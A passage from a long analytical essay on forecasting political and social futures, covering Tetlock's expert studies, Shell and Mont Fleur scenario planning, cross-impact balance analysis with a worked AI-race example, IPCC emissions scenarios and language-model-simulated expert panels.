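The French author Michel Garder predicted in a book that the Soviet Union would collapse by 1970. *Predictions of the collapse of the Soviet Union*, an encyclopedia article, describes how the political scientist Frederick Barghoorn dismissed the book as the latest in "a long line" of such predictions. Other well-informed people expected the opposite. In the late 1950s the sociologist C. Wright Mills saw that the Soviet economy was growing at 6 per cent a year and the American one at 3, and predicted that the Soviets would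 overtake the United States within a decade or two. He mistook the rapid growth of a country that was just industrialising for a lasting advantage of central planning.

Memory of failed predictions is also unreliable. Almost everyone believes that the CIA missed the Soviet collapse, but The National Interest's *The CIA Vindicated* argues that the agency predicted it. Settling such a dispute requires checking what analysts wrote at the time and how much confidence they expressed.

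Nobody can calculate a success rate from a sample like this, but readers can still use remembered predictions to test individual links in a chain of assumptions. In 1936 Leon Trotsky, the exiled Bolshevik leader, hoped for a workers' revolution against Stalin's officials, which never came. He also considered what would happen if a capitalist party took power instead, and said it would find "no small number of ready servants" among the officials, managers and party secretaries. That condition was not met until 1991. Many Soviet officials and factory directors did then become politicians and owners in the new order.

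### Tetlock's experts

Philip Tetlock avoided the bias by collecting forecasts before anyone knew how they would turn out. From the mid-1980s to 2003, he questioned 284 people who made their living by commenting or advising on politics and economics. A typical question offered three outcomes, such as a governing party losing power, keeping the same strength or growing stronger, and the expert gave each a probability. *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reports about 82,000 of these probabilities, from some 27,000 forecasts.

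Tetlock compared the experts with several simple rules. One gave each outcome an equal chance, and the experts did little or no better on average. Other rules assumed that recent conditions or rates of change would continue, and Tetlock found no subject on which people clearly beat them. Specialists were hardly more accurate than well-read people from other fields. About 15 per cent of the events that experts called impossible happened, and about a quarter of those they called certain did not.

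The success of these rules does not vindicate Burnham, although he also assumed that things would go on as they were. The rules dealt mostly with ordinary changes over a few years, whereas Burnham predicted a permanent map of the world from a few months of German victories. Such rules also miss rare upheavals. Someone who predicted every year that the Soviet Union would survive the next year would have been wrong only once, when it collapsed in 1991.

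The experts' accuracy depended on how they thought rather than on their politics. Tetlock used the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's names for two styles of thinking. "Hedgehogs" explain most things by one big idea, while "foxes" draw on many ideas and expect exceptions. Foxes were more accurate, mainly because hedgehogs gave too many probabilities near zero or one. Hedgehogs did worst on long-range questions in their own field, where they knew enough to find an argument for almost anything.

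Hedgehogs are less accurate on average, but they sometimes make a bold, correct prediction that cautious people would have missed. Burnham and Collins both reasoned from one theory, and only Collins got the main outcome right. Tetlock's results suggest discounting such predictions, but they can't be used to tell which hedgehog will be the exception. Journalists tend to make the problem worse, probably because they prefer confident stories. Tetlock found that the experts they consulted most were less accurate than the others.

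Most of these questions looked only a few years ahead. Tetlock and colleagues returned to the longer ones in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2023), using forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which states' borders would change. The question about borders is closer to the one Amalrik and Collins tried to answer.

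## How does scenario planning build several conditional futures?

Tetlock's specialists could not beat generalists at predicting where borders would move, yet companies and political parties still have to make decisions that take decades to play out. Planners can instead prepare for several possible futures. Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, argues for this approach, drawing on his decade in charge of the work at Royal Dutch Shell. He thought forecasts were dangerous because they are usually about right, so people learn to trust them. But they assume that tomorrow will be much like today, and they fail when a major shift makes a whole strategy obsolete.

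Planners call the procedure that grew out of Shell's work "intuitive logics", because participants reason about causes in discussion instead of running a statistical model. Wright, Cairns and colleagues (2019), in *Scenario analysis to support decision making in addressing wicked problems*, found versions with anything from five to fifteen or more steps. A newspaper in the country with the two-term limit might use it like this:

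1. Set the decision and the horizon. The owners must decide whether to build a printing works in the capital, which would take ten years to pay for itself.
2. List the driving forces, meaning the outside influences on the result. Planners usually look for them under political, economic, social, technological, environmental and legal headings. Here they include the president's ambitions, the price of paper and readers' move to their phones.
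3. Separate what is already determined from what is uncertain. Four of the nine constitutional judges will reach retirement age within six years, whoever governs. Nobody knows whether the president will leave office on time.
4. Choose the critical uncertainties. With two of them, planners draw a pair of axes and get four futures. They can also ask a series of questions, each of which splits the path.
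5. Write a causal story for each future, explaining how the country gets there from today.
6. Test every option against every future.
7. Choose signposts that would show which future is becoming more likely.

If the owners choose the president's departure and the advertising market as their axes, the test of the printing works might have the following results.

| | Advertising grows | Advertising shrinks |
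|---|---|---|
| **President leaves on time** | The works pays for itself | The works loses money, but the owners can sell it |
| **President stays** | The works makes money until a friend of the president wants it | The owners sell to that friend for almost nothing |

Building the works is a good choice in only one of the four futures. Renting presses would earn less in that future, but the newspaper could survive on rented presses in all four, so a cautious owner might rent.

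In the basic procedure, the scenarios describe only the conditions the newspaper will face, not the newspaper's own actions. That is reasonable for a firm with little influence over politics, but a governing party that used the method this way would leave out its own actions, which are one of the main causes of the outcome.

### What Wack thought was already determined

Shell tried a grid like this in France around 1970. One axis was whether natural gas would be plentiful, and the other was whether France would open up an oil market that favoured national companies. Wack found the resulting strategies "obvious, simplistic, and conflicting". In 1971 his team wrote four internally consistent scenarios for the world oil market, but Shell's top managers could not see how to use them either.

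Wack concluded that planners had paid too much attention to obvious uncertainties and too little to what was already determined. After heavy monsoon rain has fallen on the upper Ganges, for example, anyone who knows the river can predict that it will have extraordinary effects at Rishikesh within two days and at Benares some days later.

His team looked for the equivalent in the oil market by studying the producers one at a time. Saudi Arabia had huge reserves but could not usefully spend the income from pumping at full speed, so it would do better to leave oil in the ground. Indonesia had a large population and could have spent the money but lacked the reserves. The United States, western Europe and Japan were about to need much more imported oil every year. A shortage therefore looked unavoidable, even though nobody had decided to cause one.

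In September 1972 the team presented two families of scenarios. In the A family, an oil shortage arrives around 1975, and either private firms solve it, governments step in, or nobody solves it. In the B family, enough oil turns up to avoid one. Wack wanted managers to stop believing in the B family, so the team set out what each scenario required. The "three miracles" scenario needed enormous discoveries in every oil region at once, producers willing to drain their reserves to suit their customers, and no wars or accidents. Shell's explorers gave each region a 30 per cent chance of finding enough. If there were three such regions and their chances were independent, the probability of all three succeeding would be less than 3 per cent, before accounting for the other two miracles.

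Wack was therefore using conditional scenarios partly to argue for a forecast. By 1973 his team had dropped the B family and put the shortage into every main scenario. They could not say when prices would jump or how far, but "we knew it would happen". If that prediction had been wrong, every main scenario would have been wrong too, so the team added two "phantom" scenarios in which the shortage came five or fifteen years late, to measure how much Shell would regret preparing too early. Harvard Business Review's (2013) claim that Shell-style scenario planning has never really been about predicting the future is true only of what the team left open, such as whether governments would intervene or rely on the market.

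Wack says that in the months after the 1972 presentations, no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were really acting on them. He decided that his job was to change how managers pictured their business. He thought the 1973 scenarios did this much better, though he admits that the oil embargo of October 1973 convinced anyone who still had doubts. This is the inventor's own account, written twelve years after the embargo. Schoemaker and Phadnis (2026), in *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick*, report that the method became established at Shell only after training, coordination and a redesign of the company's planning system. According to strategy+business, most companies find it hard to base real decisions on the scenarios they imagine.

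In politics, fewer things are determined than it seems. Even the retirement dates of constitutional judges can change, because a government can change the retirement age. In 2012, Hungary's government lowered the retirement age for judges from 70 to 62, which removed many senior judges early.

### Mont Fleur

South Africans used scenario planning during a change of regime. The government released Nelson Mandela and legalised the African National Congress (ANC) in February 1990, and the first election open to all races took place in April 1994. *The Mont Fleur Scenarios* (1992), published by the American scenario consultancy Global Business Network, describes how South Africans set up dozens of forums in those years to discuss issues ranging from housing to the constitution. One forum met at Mont Fleur, a conference centre near Stellenbosch, to consider what the country might be like in 2002.

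Pieter le Roux, an economist at the University of the Western Cape, convened the Mont Fleur exercise after being asked to organise yet another conference on the economy. He brought together 22 people. Trevor Manuel and Tito Mboweni came from the ANC's economic planning department, and Mosebyane Malatsi was an economist with the rival Pan Africanist Congress. The business participants included a senior manager from the Chamber of Mines and Christo Wiese, a retail executive who sat on the president's economic council. Adam Kahane of Shell led the discussions. Nobody came from the Inkatha Freedom Party, and Kahane later said this omission had diminished the project. The list of participants identifies nobody as a politician from the governing National Party.

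The group held three workshops between September 1991 and March 1992. It started with 30 stories, including a revolution, a right-wing revolt and economic growth through repression. It kept a story only if its supporters could convince the others that it was plausible and consistent. At the first workshop, for example, it dropped a story in which the Chinese Red Army helped to liberate the country. The group cut the 30 stories to nine and then to four, which it arranged by three questions: whether negotiations would produce a settlement, whether the transition would be rapid and decisive if they did, and whether the new government's policies would be sustainable if it was.

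| Future | Answers | Regime | Economic policy and its result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ostrich | No settlement | The government forms a "moderate alliance" without the liberation movements and holds power by force | Money and skilled people leave, and unrest makes social spending ineffective |
| Lame Duck | Settlement, slow transition | A compulsory coalition, limited by minority vetoes, for most of the decade | Indecisive policies satisfy nobody, and investors wait to see who governs next |
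| Icarus | Settlement, rapid transition, unsustainable policies | An elected majority government, probably followed by authoritarian rule | A spending spree and price controls bring a year or two of boom, then collapse |
| Flight of the Flamingos | Settlement, rapid transition, sustainable policies | Inclusive democracy with a bill of rights and proportional representation | Budget discipline and targeted social spending bring growth of nearly 5 per cent a year |

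The group put together the Ostrich scenario ten days after white voters overwhelmingly backed the negotiations in a referendum. At the time, most observers expected an interim government within months, so someone choosing only the most likely branch would have dropped Ostrich. By the time the group published it that summer, the talks were in serious trouble.

South Africa ended up closest to the Flamingos. The parties reached a settlement, the new government controlled its spending, and according to Daily Maverick, the scenario described the years under Mandela and his successor Thabo Mbeki "with some accuracy". But the economy grew by about 3 per cent a year from 1994 to 2002, well short of the group's figure. The first government was also a coalition that included the National Party, which seems closer to Lame Duck. The group had warned that the boundaries between the scenarios were blurred.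 A settlement required some compromises, and the group could not say how many would cripple the government.

Kahane says the project did not resolve the crisis but helped to give people a common vocabulary. The team presented the scenarios to more than fifty groups, a national newspaper carried them as an insert, and one preacher urged a congregation to be Flamingos. The National Party leader, F. W. de Klerk, reportedly responded, "I am not an Ostrich." Kahane adds that at least one party, which he doesn't name, reconsidered its approach to the constitutional talks. The Mail & Guardian makes a much stronger claim, calling the effective use of such scenarios one of the keys to the successful transition.

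The best evidence that Mont Fleur had influence is what its participants did next. Manuel became finance minister in 1996 and Mboweni became governor of the central bank in 1999, and both were cautious with money. Writing Icarus may have taught them to fear overspending, or they may equally have feared it already and used Icarus to persuade their colleagues. Other groups were also presenting scenarios to South Africans. Foresight for Development's *Scenarios of change in South Africa* describes the "High Road" and "Low Road" that Clem Sunter of the mining company Anglo American made public in 1986 and presented to ANC leaders before the settlement, as well as later sets sponsored by financial companies. Mont Fleur's effect is hard to isolate because there is no transition without it to compare, and the most detailed account of its effects comes from a consultant who runs such exercises for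 a living.

### What exactly is conditional?

Each Mont Fleur story has the form "if these conditions hold, then this follows". In Lame Duck, if the parties settle but the transition lasts most of the decade, the government will be too weak to deal with the crisis. The group was predicting the effects of a slow transition, not that one would happen. A critic could challenge that prediction with cases of long power-sharing transitions that went well. Events in South Africa never tested Icarus, the story of a government spending spree, because no government there went on one.

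The link between condition and consequence can be weaker than it sounds. The group wrote that if the new government's policies were unsustainable, "collapse is inevitable". An unsustainable policy must end by definition, but a government could notice the danger and change course before a collapse.

As is usual in intuitive logics, the group assigned no probabilities to the four futures. Within the Ostrich scenario, however, it made a rough judgement that a return to negotiations was more likely than either a successful insurrection or warlords dividing the country.

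A set of scenarios need not cover every possibility. Three yes-or-no questions have eight combinations of answers, but the group stopped at the first "no", which left four futures. As a result, no scenario describes a slow transition under a government that also overspends.

The branches cover every possibility because each question must be answered yes or no, but the stories told about them do not. Suppose a settlement had an 80 per cent chance, a rapid transition a 60 per cent chance given a settlement, and sustainable policies a 50 per cent chance given both. The four branches would then have probabilities of 20, 32, 24 and 24 per cent, which add up to 100. If each story had an even chance of being right about what followed on its branch, there would be only a 50 per cent chance that one of the four came true. The other 50 per cent would cover outcomes the stories leave out, such as a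 slow transition that reassures investors, or a government that holds on comfortably for another decade without a settlement.

Every scenario in a set also depends on the assumptions they all share. AIDS did not decide the outcome of any Mont Fleur scenario, and the group mentioned it only in passing. By 2002, several million South Africans had HIV.

These gaps matter because the group drew a conclusion from the set as a whole. According to Kahane, the participants agreed that armed revolution, continued minority rule, tightly restricted majority rule and socialism could not work, and they arrived at the outline of the Flamingos by elimination. An argument by elimination needs a complete list of alternatives and a good reason for rejecting each one. A set of plausible stories doesn't guarantee either. The Flamingos may still have been the best available future, but showing that requires evidence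 about South Africa's politics and economy.

### Criticisms and proposed repairs

The management scholar Henry Mintzberg compared scenario analysis to a scattergun, because someone who speculates about enough futures might hit the right one. Others complained that it was an art without a theory. Wright and colleagues think the work of the economist G. L. S. Shackle can supply one. Shackle measured uncertainty by how hard a person finds an outcome to believe. Probabilities over a complete list must add up to one, so a forecaster who thinks of a new possibility has to take some probability away from the others. Degrees of disbelief don't have to add up to any fixed total, so a planner can add a fifth future without changing any view of the first four. This makes Shackle's measure useful when planners know their list of futures is incomplete. It helps less when a planner finds all four futures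 believable and can prepare for only one.

The results depend heavily on the axes, which the group chooses by judging which factors are most important and most uncertain. Suppose the newspaper had chosen whether the president stays and whether the courts remain independent. A president who outlasts the term limit has probably captured the courts, so the future in which the president stays and the courts remain independent would be unlikely, and the two axes would cover almost the same question. Systematic consistency checks can expose such conflicts between assumptions.

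A grid can also miss the extreme outcomes that matter most to the organisation. To find them, Wright and colleagues recommend the "backwards logic method", in which planners start from a future where their objectives have completely succeeded or failed and work back to possible causes. The newspaper's owners would start from its closure and might realise that the government could refuse them a licence to import paper, a possibility that neither axis would have suggested.

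In the basic procedure, participants give the causal chains inside the stories little scrutiny and mostly look for an earlier event that brings about a later one. James Derbyshire and George Wright propose that they also look for the other kinds of cause that Aristotle distinguished. In Lame Duck, this would mean asking what the veto rules allow (formal cause), what each party wants from the coalition (final cause), and at what point worried investors turn a slowdown into capital flight (material cause). A group that asks these questions will probably notice more ways for a link to fail, but it still needs evidence to judge how likely each failure is.

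Even a sound chain describes only one way its future could come about, so its signposts can mislead. Anyone relying on Amalrik, for example, would have been misled by watching the Soviet-Chinese border. Wright and colleagues suggest watching more widely and asking outsiders what the organisation has missed. If outsiders rate a factor as far more important and uncertain than insiders do, the organisation probably has a blind spot there.

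The result also depends on who takes part. Colleagues from one organisation tend to see the world similarly, and junior staff may not contradict their managers. Facilitators can ask one subgroup to attack another's story, or use a Delphi survey, in which experts give their views anonymously and revise them after reading everyone else's. In a 1989 study by David Schweiger and colleagues, members of groups that argued in a structured way rated their own decisions more highly than members of consensus-seeking groups did, but the study does not show that those decisions turned out better.

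When important people are missing, others can play their parts. Wright and colleagues cite research in which people who acted out a role made better decisions than people who only thought about it. At Mont Fleur, someone could have played Inkatha's leader, Mangosuthu Buthelezi, whose party agreed to take part in the 1994 election only a week before the vote.

Testing the options is often the crudest step, in which participants give each option ticks or crosses under each future. Planners can instead score the options against several weighted objectives, but the weights may need to change from one future to another. The newspaper, for example, would care more about cash if advertising collapsed. A large table can also require more judgements than busy people will make. Wright, Cairns and Paul Goodwin, who helped to devise several of the repairs they review, acknowledge that none of these repairs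 has solved the problem of getting participants to act on what they agree. In a project that Cairns and colleagues described in 2013, senior people from several organisations agreed on a list of actions and accepted personal responsibility for them. Months later, the researchers found little or no sign that anyone had followed up.

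## How can a set of assumptions be tested for consistency?

At Mont Fleur, participants decided whether a story was consistent by arguing about it. This gets harder as the number of factors grows, because each factor may influence all the others. With twelve factors, there are 132 possible influences. In *Objectivity and a comparison of methodological scenario approaches for climate change research*, Lloyd and Schweizer (2013) doubt that individuals or groups can keep the relationships among so many factors in mind at once.

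A one-way chain avoids the difficulty by leaving most of these influences out, since later events cannot affect earlier assumptions. The chain can therefore end up contradicting the assumption it started from, even if every link is sound. Suppose a writer assumes that the president's friends in the term-limit country will go on owning newspapers. Their papers help the party win its majority, the term limit is removed, and the president fills the courts with loyalists. Investors who no longer trust the courts then leave, the friends' other businesses lose money, and they have to sell the papers.

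A writer who works through the story year by year can catch this mistake by asking at each stage whether the friends can still afford newspapers. The mistake is more likely when the writer makes an assumption at the beginning and never returns to it. It is serious when predicting a regime because a regime is supposed to last, so the friendly press, the loyal judges and the economy that pays for them must all exist at the same time.

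### Striking out impossible pairs

The simplest systematic check is morphological analysis, which the Swiss astronomer Fritz Zwicky developed in the 1940s and the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, has since applied to advanced AI. The analyst lists the factors that matter and the states that each could take. Each combination of one state per factor is a candidate future. The analyst then checks the states in pairs and removes every candidate containing two states that could not occur together.

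In an invented example with three factors, one country's lead in AI is wide or narrow, one government or several control the most advanced systems, and the leader's rivals race to catch up or cooperate. This gives eight combinations. If the analyst decides that several governments could not share control while one country has a wide lead, that rules out two combinations. If the analyst also decides that one government could not keep sole control with a narrow lead, that rules out two more, and four remain.

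The method saves far more work on larger problems. Fifteen factors with three states each have more than 14 million combinations, but an analyst can check them all by judging 945 pairs of states.

Judging pairs has limits, though. Each pair is either allowed or forbidden, so the analyst must rule out a pair that is merely unlikely or treat it like any other allowed pair. Three states can also be compatible two at a time but not all together. A government may be able to raise pensions and cut taxes, or do either while balancing the budget, but not do all three. Forbidding a pair also doesn't show which of the two states would prevail.

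### Adding up the influences

Cross-impact methods use scores rather than yes-or-no judgements. Gordon and Hayward introduced the first such method in 1968. Critics objected that these methods applied complex calculations to experts' rough judgements. *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis* (Weimer-Jehle, 2009) sets out the mathematics of cross-impact balance, a simpler version that needs only addition and comparison.

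Experts judge how strongly each state of a factor promotes or hinders each state of every other factor, usually on a scale from −3 to +3. To test a combination, the analyst supposes that all its states hold and adds up the scores that they give to each state of a factor. The chosen state passes if no other state of the same factor scores higher. If every factor passes, the combination is consistent. In symbols, the rule is:

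Σᵢ Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, zⱼ) ≥ Σᵢ Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, l), for every factor j and every state l of that factor

Here zᵢ is the state chosen for factor i, and Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, l) is the score for how strongly that state promotes state l of factor j. The left side is the total support for the chosen state of factor j, and the right side is the total support for any alternative state. A tie is enough to pass, though Weimer-Jehle calls a scenario that passes only by a tie "marginal".

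Each factor therefore counts as both a cause and an effect. In Weimer-Jehle's example, five acquaintances each approve of a proposal, reject it or don't care, and scores show who listens to whom. Of the 243 combinations, only two are consistent. In one, nobody cares. In the other, Nancy and Max approve while Tom, Ray and Helen reject. A list of direct influences would not make it obvious that Tom and Ray agree in both cases, since neither influences the other directly. They agree partly because both listen to Helen.

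Weimer-Jehle also recommends that the scores for one state's effects on all the states of another factor add up to zero, since anything that promotes one outcome hinders the alternatives. If the other factor has only two states, the second score is the negative of the first.

### A worked example

The analyst might give the three AI factors these scores. The table shows only each factor's first state, because the second gets the opposite score.

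| If this holds | Wide lead | One government | Rivals race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide lead | – | +2 | +1 |
| Narrow lead | – | −2 | −1 |
| One government in control | +1 | – | +2 |
| Several governments in control | −1 | – | −2 |
| Rivals race | 0 | +1 | – |
| Rivals cooperate | −1 | −1 | – |

The +2 in the last column reflects a belief that other countries would fear a government with sole control and try hard to catch up. The −1 at the bottom of the first column reflects a belief that cooperating countries share research, which narrows the lead.

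In the next table, a positive total favours the first state of a factor (wide, one or race) and a negative total the second (narrow, several or cooperate).

| Combination | Total for wide | Total for one | Total for race | States that fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide, one, race | +1 | +3 | +3 | None |
| Wide, one, cooperate | 0 | +1 | +3 | Cooperate |
| Wide, several, race | −1 | +3 | −1 | All three |
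| Wide, several, cooperate | −2 | +1 | −1 | Wide, several |
| Narrow, one, race | +1 | −1 | +1 | Narrow, one |
| Narrow, one, cooperate | 0 | −3 | +1 | One, cooperate |
| Narrow, several, race | −1 | −1 | −3 | Race |
| Narrow, several, cooperate | −2 | −3 | −3 | None |

Two of the eight combinations are consistent. In one, a country with a wide lead has sole control and its rivals race to catch up. In the other, the lead is narrow, several governments share control, and rivals cooperate. Four combinations, including these two, passed the check of pairs, and the scores ruled out the other two.

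An inconsistent combination could still occur, but according to the scores it would not last. To see what might replace it, an analyst can switch the failing states and test again until nothing fails. Weimer-Jehle describes four rules for doing this. All four lead to the same set of consistent scenarios, but from the same starting point they can reach different scenarios in that set. In the third row, for example, all three states fail. Switching them all at once leads, after two more rounds, to a narrow lead, several governments and cooperation. Switching only the worst failure, control by several governments, leads directly to a wide lead, one government and a race.

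The choice of rule therefore affects how many starting combinations lead to each scenario. If the analyst switches every failing state at once and leaves ties alone, six of the eight lead to control by several governments. If the analyst switches only the worst failure each time, or all of the worst failures if they tie, the split is four and four. Zhao (2023), in *An approach to extend Cross-Impact Balance method in multiple timespans*, proposes treating the scenario with the highest count in each period as part of the most probable path, but acknowledges that the counts depend on the rule. I don't think such a count should be read as a probability, because it gives all eight starting points equal weight and nobody has evidence about which rule real governments follow.

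### Changing one judgement

Suppose a colleague disagrees with the analyst about how a wide lead affects rivals. The analyst thinks it alarms them into racing, which is why they scored it +1. The colleague thinks rivals far behind will give up and bargain, while rivals close behind will race because they might win. The colleague therefore scores a wide lead at −3 for racing and a narrow lead at +3, and leaves every other score unchanged.

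The combination of a wide lead, one government and racing is now inconsistent, because the total for racing is −3 + 2 = −1. The same combination with cooperation instead of racing is consistent, with a total of +1 for one government and a tie at zero for a wide lead. With a narrow lead and several governments, the total for racing is +3 − 2 = +1, so the rivals race. There are again two consistent scenarios, but in each the rivals do the opposite of what they did before.

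Both versions are perfectly consistent by their own scores. The test can show that a set of assumptions conflicts with the judgements behind it, but it can't show which judgements are right. Anyone who sees only the final scenarios can't tell that they depend on one opinion about how rivals react to falling behind.

The analyst can, however, test how much disagreement over a score it takes to change the result. With any score from +3 to −1 for the effect of a wide lead on racing, and the opposite score for a narrow lead, the original two scenarios remain the only consistent ones. At −2, all four scenarios that passed the check of pairs are consistent. The score has to be −3, the lowest on the scale, for the colleague's two scenarios to be the only consistent ones. The original result is therefore fairly robust to this judgement, but the colleague's is not.

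The tie is another weakness in the colleague's version. If cooperation narrows the lead slightly more than they both assumed, at −2 instead of −1, a wide lead no longer passes the consistency test. The only consistent scenario left is a narrow lead with several governments and a race, so a one-point change has removed the only future in which one government has sole control. The same change does not affect the analyst's original result.

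In both original pairs, a wide lead goes with one government and a narrow lead with several. This result is tentative because the analyst and the colleague gave the same scores for how the lead affects control. A third person might think that a wide lead in AI would not let a government exclude others that have nuclear weapons, and would score that link quite differently.

Adding scores also assumes that each influence has the same strength whatever else is true. A wide lead might persuade rivals to negotiate only if the leader offers them a share of the benefits. No single score for a pair of factors can express that condition, so the analyst would need an extra factor or a special rule.

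### The climate panel's emissions scenarios

The best-known test of published scenarios concerns climate change. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, needed descriptions of how societies might develop so that modellers could estimate future emissions. Its writers chose two axes, as Shell's planners had done in France. They asked whether the world would become more global or more regional, and whether governments would put conventional economic growth or sustainable development first.

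The IPCC's *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* (2000) labels the four resulting futures A1, A2, B1 and B2, and treats them as equally possible. In A2, for instance, the world is regional and growth comes first, so economies grow slowly, populations grow fast and people keep burning cheap fossil fuels. The report also splits A1, the global world where growth comes first, into versions that rely on fossil fuels (A1FI), other energy sources (A1T) or a balance of the two (A1B).

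Schweizer and Kriegler (2012), in *Improving environmental change research with systematic techniques for qualitative scenarios*, used cross-impact balance to check the IPCC's four storylines and found that their internal consistency varied widely. They also generated and ranked a very large number of other combinations of assumptions, and found that the IPCC's set underrepresented highly carbon-intensive development.

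Vanessa Schweizer had done an earlier version of the test for her doctorate. Her *2008-2010 Energy Fellowship Report* describes some of the IPCC's scenarios as self-reinforcing and others as unstable, more like a passing transition than a long-term trend. Futures whose emissions might exceed anything in the IPCC's set were perfectly consistent, and they stayed consistent when she changed the judgements. The low-carbon A1T scenarios became much more consistent once she assumed that global environmental policy had a stronger influence on energy systems. Their consistency therefore depended heavily on how effective the scorer thought such policy would be.

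Schweizer points out that her results fitted recent observations, in which global emissions tracked the highest rates the IPCC had considered. This somewhat supports the method, which drew attention to a future that the IPCC's writers had neglected. But a consistent future can still be improbable, and a few years of emissions data can't show which scenario will describe the rest of the century.

Lloyd and Schweizer argue that scientific assessments should prefer cross-impact balance to group discussion. Other people can check a written score, whereas storyline writers usually leave their assumptions unstated. Joseph Alcamo, who first proposed linking storylines to simulations, admitted that this made storylines difficult or impossible to reproduce. Schweizer co-wrote both the test and the case for the method, so an outside assessment is useful. In *Telling better stories*, Kemp-Benedict concluded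 that the method should help in building the next round of climate scenarios, and would help more alongside techniques that ensure variety. Variety matters partly because the highest-ranked combinations may differ only in detail.

The method has since become common in energy research. *Socio-technical energy scenarios* (Weimer-Jehle, Vögele and colleagues, 2020) collected 13 reports that used it. Such studies typically have 10 to 20 factors with two to four states each, and their scores come from published research, experts or people with a stake in the outcome. More recently, *Using Cross-Impact Balance Analysis to Quantify the Internal Consistency of Energy Transition* (Song, Zhang and Lu) applied it to carbon neutrality scenarios.

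### Experts played by a language model

Collecting the scores takes a lot of work. Fifteen factors with three states each need 1,890 scores, because the influence of A on B may differ from that of B on A, so each direction is scored separately. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (Ross and Ross, 2026) used a language model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, to get scores for a problem of this size. The paper has not been peer-reviewed.

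The subject was Germany's energy system up to 2050. The model played five experts, in policy, technology, infrastructure, society and international affairs. Ross and Ross told the experts to criticise one another and not to agree too quickly, but they had to agree on one answer to each question. The panel also had to rate its confidence in every score from 1 to 5.

Ross and Ross simulated 10,000 paths in five-year steps instead of listing all the consistent combinations. In each run they varied the scores at random, with larger variations where the panel was less confident, and added shocks to represent disturbances that the scores leave out. They could also add special rules, which are one way to handle an influence that depends on a third factor. For example, if the public accepts new energy projects and officials issue permits quickly, the score for how much fast permits help the electricity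 grid expand rises by one point.

The model then simulated ten stakeholders, including industry, unions and environmental groups, who chose one path. It also simulated three modelling specialists, who turned that path into numbers. In the chosen path, Germany reaches net zero with little use of hydrogen. This isn't evidence that Germany is likely to do so, because Ross and Ross had told the simulated stakeholders to prefer paths that reach net zero by 2050.

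The path also shows that a consistent series of states can lack an explanation. Climate policy stays at a medium level until 2040 and becomes strict in 2045. The panel had decided that policy could change by chance between periods, and in this run it happened to do so then. Read as a story, the change looks like a government making a last push towards its target. Ross and Ross warn that causal language in the story is interpretation, and that consistent scores do not guarantee a coherent narrative.

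Ross and Ross say the approach can produce a new set of scenarios in days instead of months, and they kept more than 250,000 words of transcript so that others can trace each decision. The transcripts make the scores easier to inspect but not more accurate. They report no comparison with a panel of human experts. One model played all five experts, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among five people who had learned about the subject separately. Using such a panel to predict a political regime would add another problem, because the model has probably learned from the popular stories about the future that the test is supposed to check.

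### Shocks and uncertain scores

In a second paper that has not been through peer review, Ross (2026), in *From transient shocks to unexpected outcomes*, one of the two researchers used the simulated panel's scores to study why scenarios end differently. He ran the model 500 times under each of several set-ups:

- Random disturbances throughout, with one much stronger shock in 2030.
- Three alternative sets of scores, each with its own strength of disturbance.
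- Scores drawn at random around the panel's answers, with the spread growing over time.
- Random disturbances alone, as a comparison.

High emissions were rare at every date under all of these. They made up a noticeable share of the endings only when the scores themselves were uncertain, occurring in 14 of 500 runs (2.8 per cent). An analyst who used only the panel's best estimates might have concluded that such an ending was impossible.

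Ross cautions that 2.8 per cent is a share of simulated runs, not a tested probability. It depends on how quickly he let the uncertainty grow. The spread of each score doubles in the second period and triples in the third, so a score the panel was unsure about can soon take almost any value on the scale. All the runs also start with every factor in its middle state, and the panel's scores strongly favour net zero. Under Schweizer's scores, by contrast, carbon-intensive futures were perfectly consistent. Her scores covered the whole world and the panel's covered one country, so the results don't contradict each other, but both depend heavily on the scores.

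In the runs with a strong shock in 2030, 43 per cent of periods ended in an inconsistent combination. If real societies behave like this, they may spend much of their time in transitional arrangements, which a forecaster who looks only at consistent end states will miss. However, Ross limited how many corrections the model could make in each period, so the figure partly reflects that limit.

The set-ups can't show how much any single cause matters, because each differs from the others in several ways. Ross calls such simulations "structured expert judgement stepped through time" and rejects treating them as tested models of how a society adjusts. The simulations also can't reveal a factor that nobody listed. The Mont Fleur scenarios omitted AIDS, and no number of runs would have added it. Ross suggests searching for missing factors in workshops, or including doubtful ones in some runs and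 leaving them out of others.

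## Which approach improves judgement and decisions?

Ross's runs show how a set of scores behaves, but not whether people judge better after working with scenarios. Researchers have tested this on people, but have measured different outcomes. The owners of the newspaper in the term-limit country might leave a scenario workshop with more futures in mind, more accurate probabilities, or a better decision about the printing works. One of these doesn't guarantee another. An owner who has thought of twenty ways to lose the newspaper may become far too pessimistic about its prospects and still make a good decision by renting presses.

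Scenario methods are popular, but there is little evidence on whether they improve judgement. By 1981, 38 per cent of America's thousand largest companies reported using scenarios. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, found only three experiments on whether scenarios influence managers' judgement, and all three had used students as participants.

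### Effects on confidence

In two experiments reported in *Multiple Scenario Development* (Schoemaker, 1993), MBA students forecast quantities connected with a strategic question of their choice, such as a profit margin or a market share, and put a range around each figure to show how sure they were. They gave wider ranges after using scenarios. Schoemaker suggests that scenarios counter overconfidence through another bias, the conjunction fallacy. A detailed story seems more probable than it should, which helps people who are too sure of one future to take others seriously.

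In *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting*, Kuhn and Sniezek (1996) asked psychology undergraduates to forecast such things as world population and the murder rate in Chicago over five decades. Students who had read one or more scenarios were more confident in their forecasts than a control group who had read none.

Phadnis and colleagues point out that Schoemaker had no control group, so his students might have widened their ranges merely because someone asked them twice. His students also knew more about their subject. A wider range is more likely to contain the true value, but it is an improvement only if the old one was too narrow.

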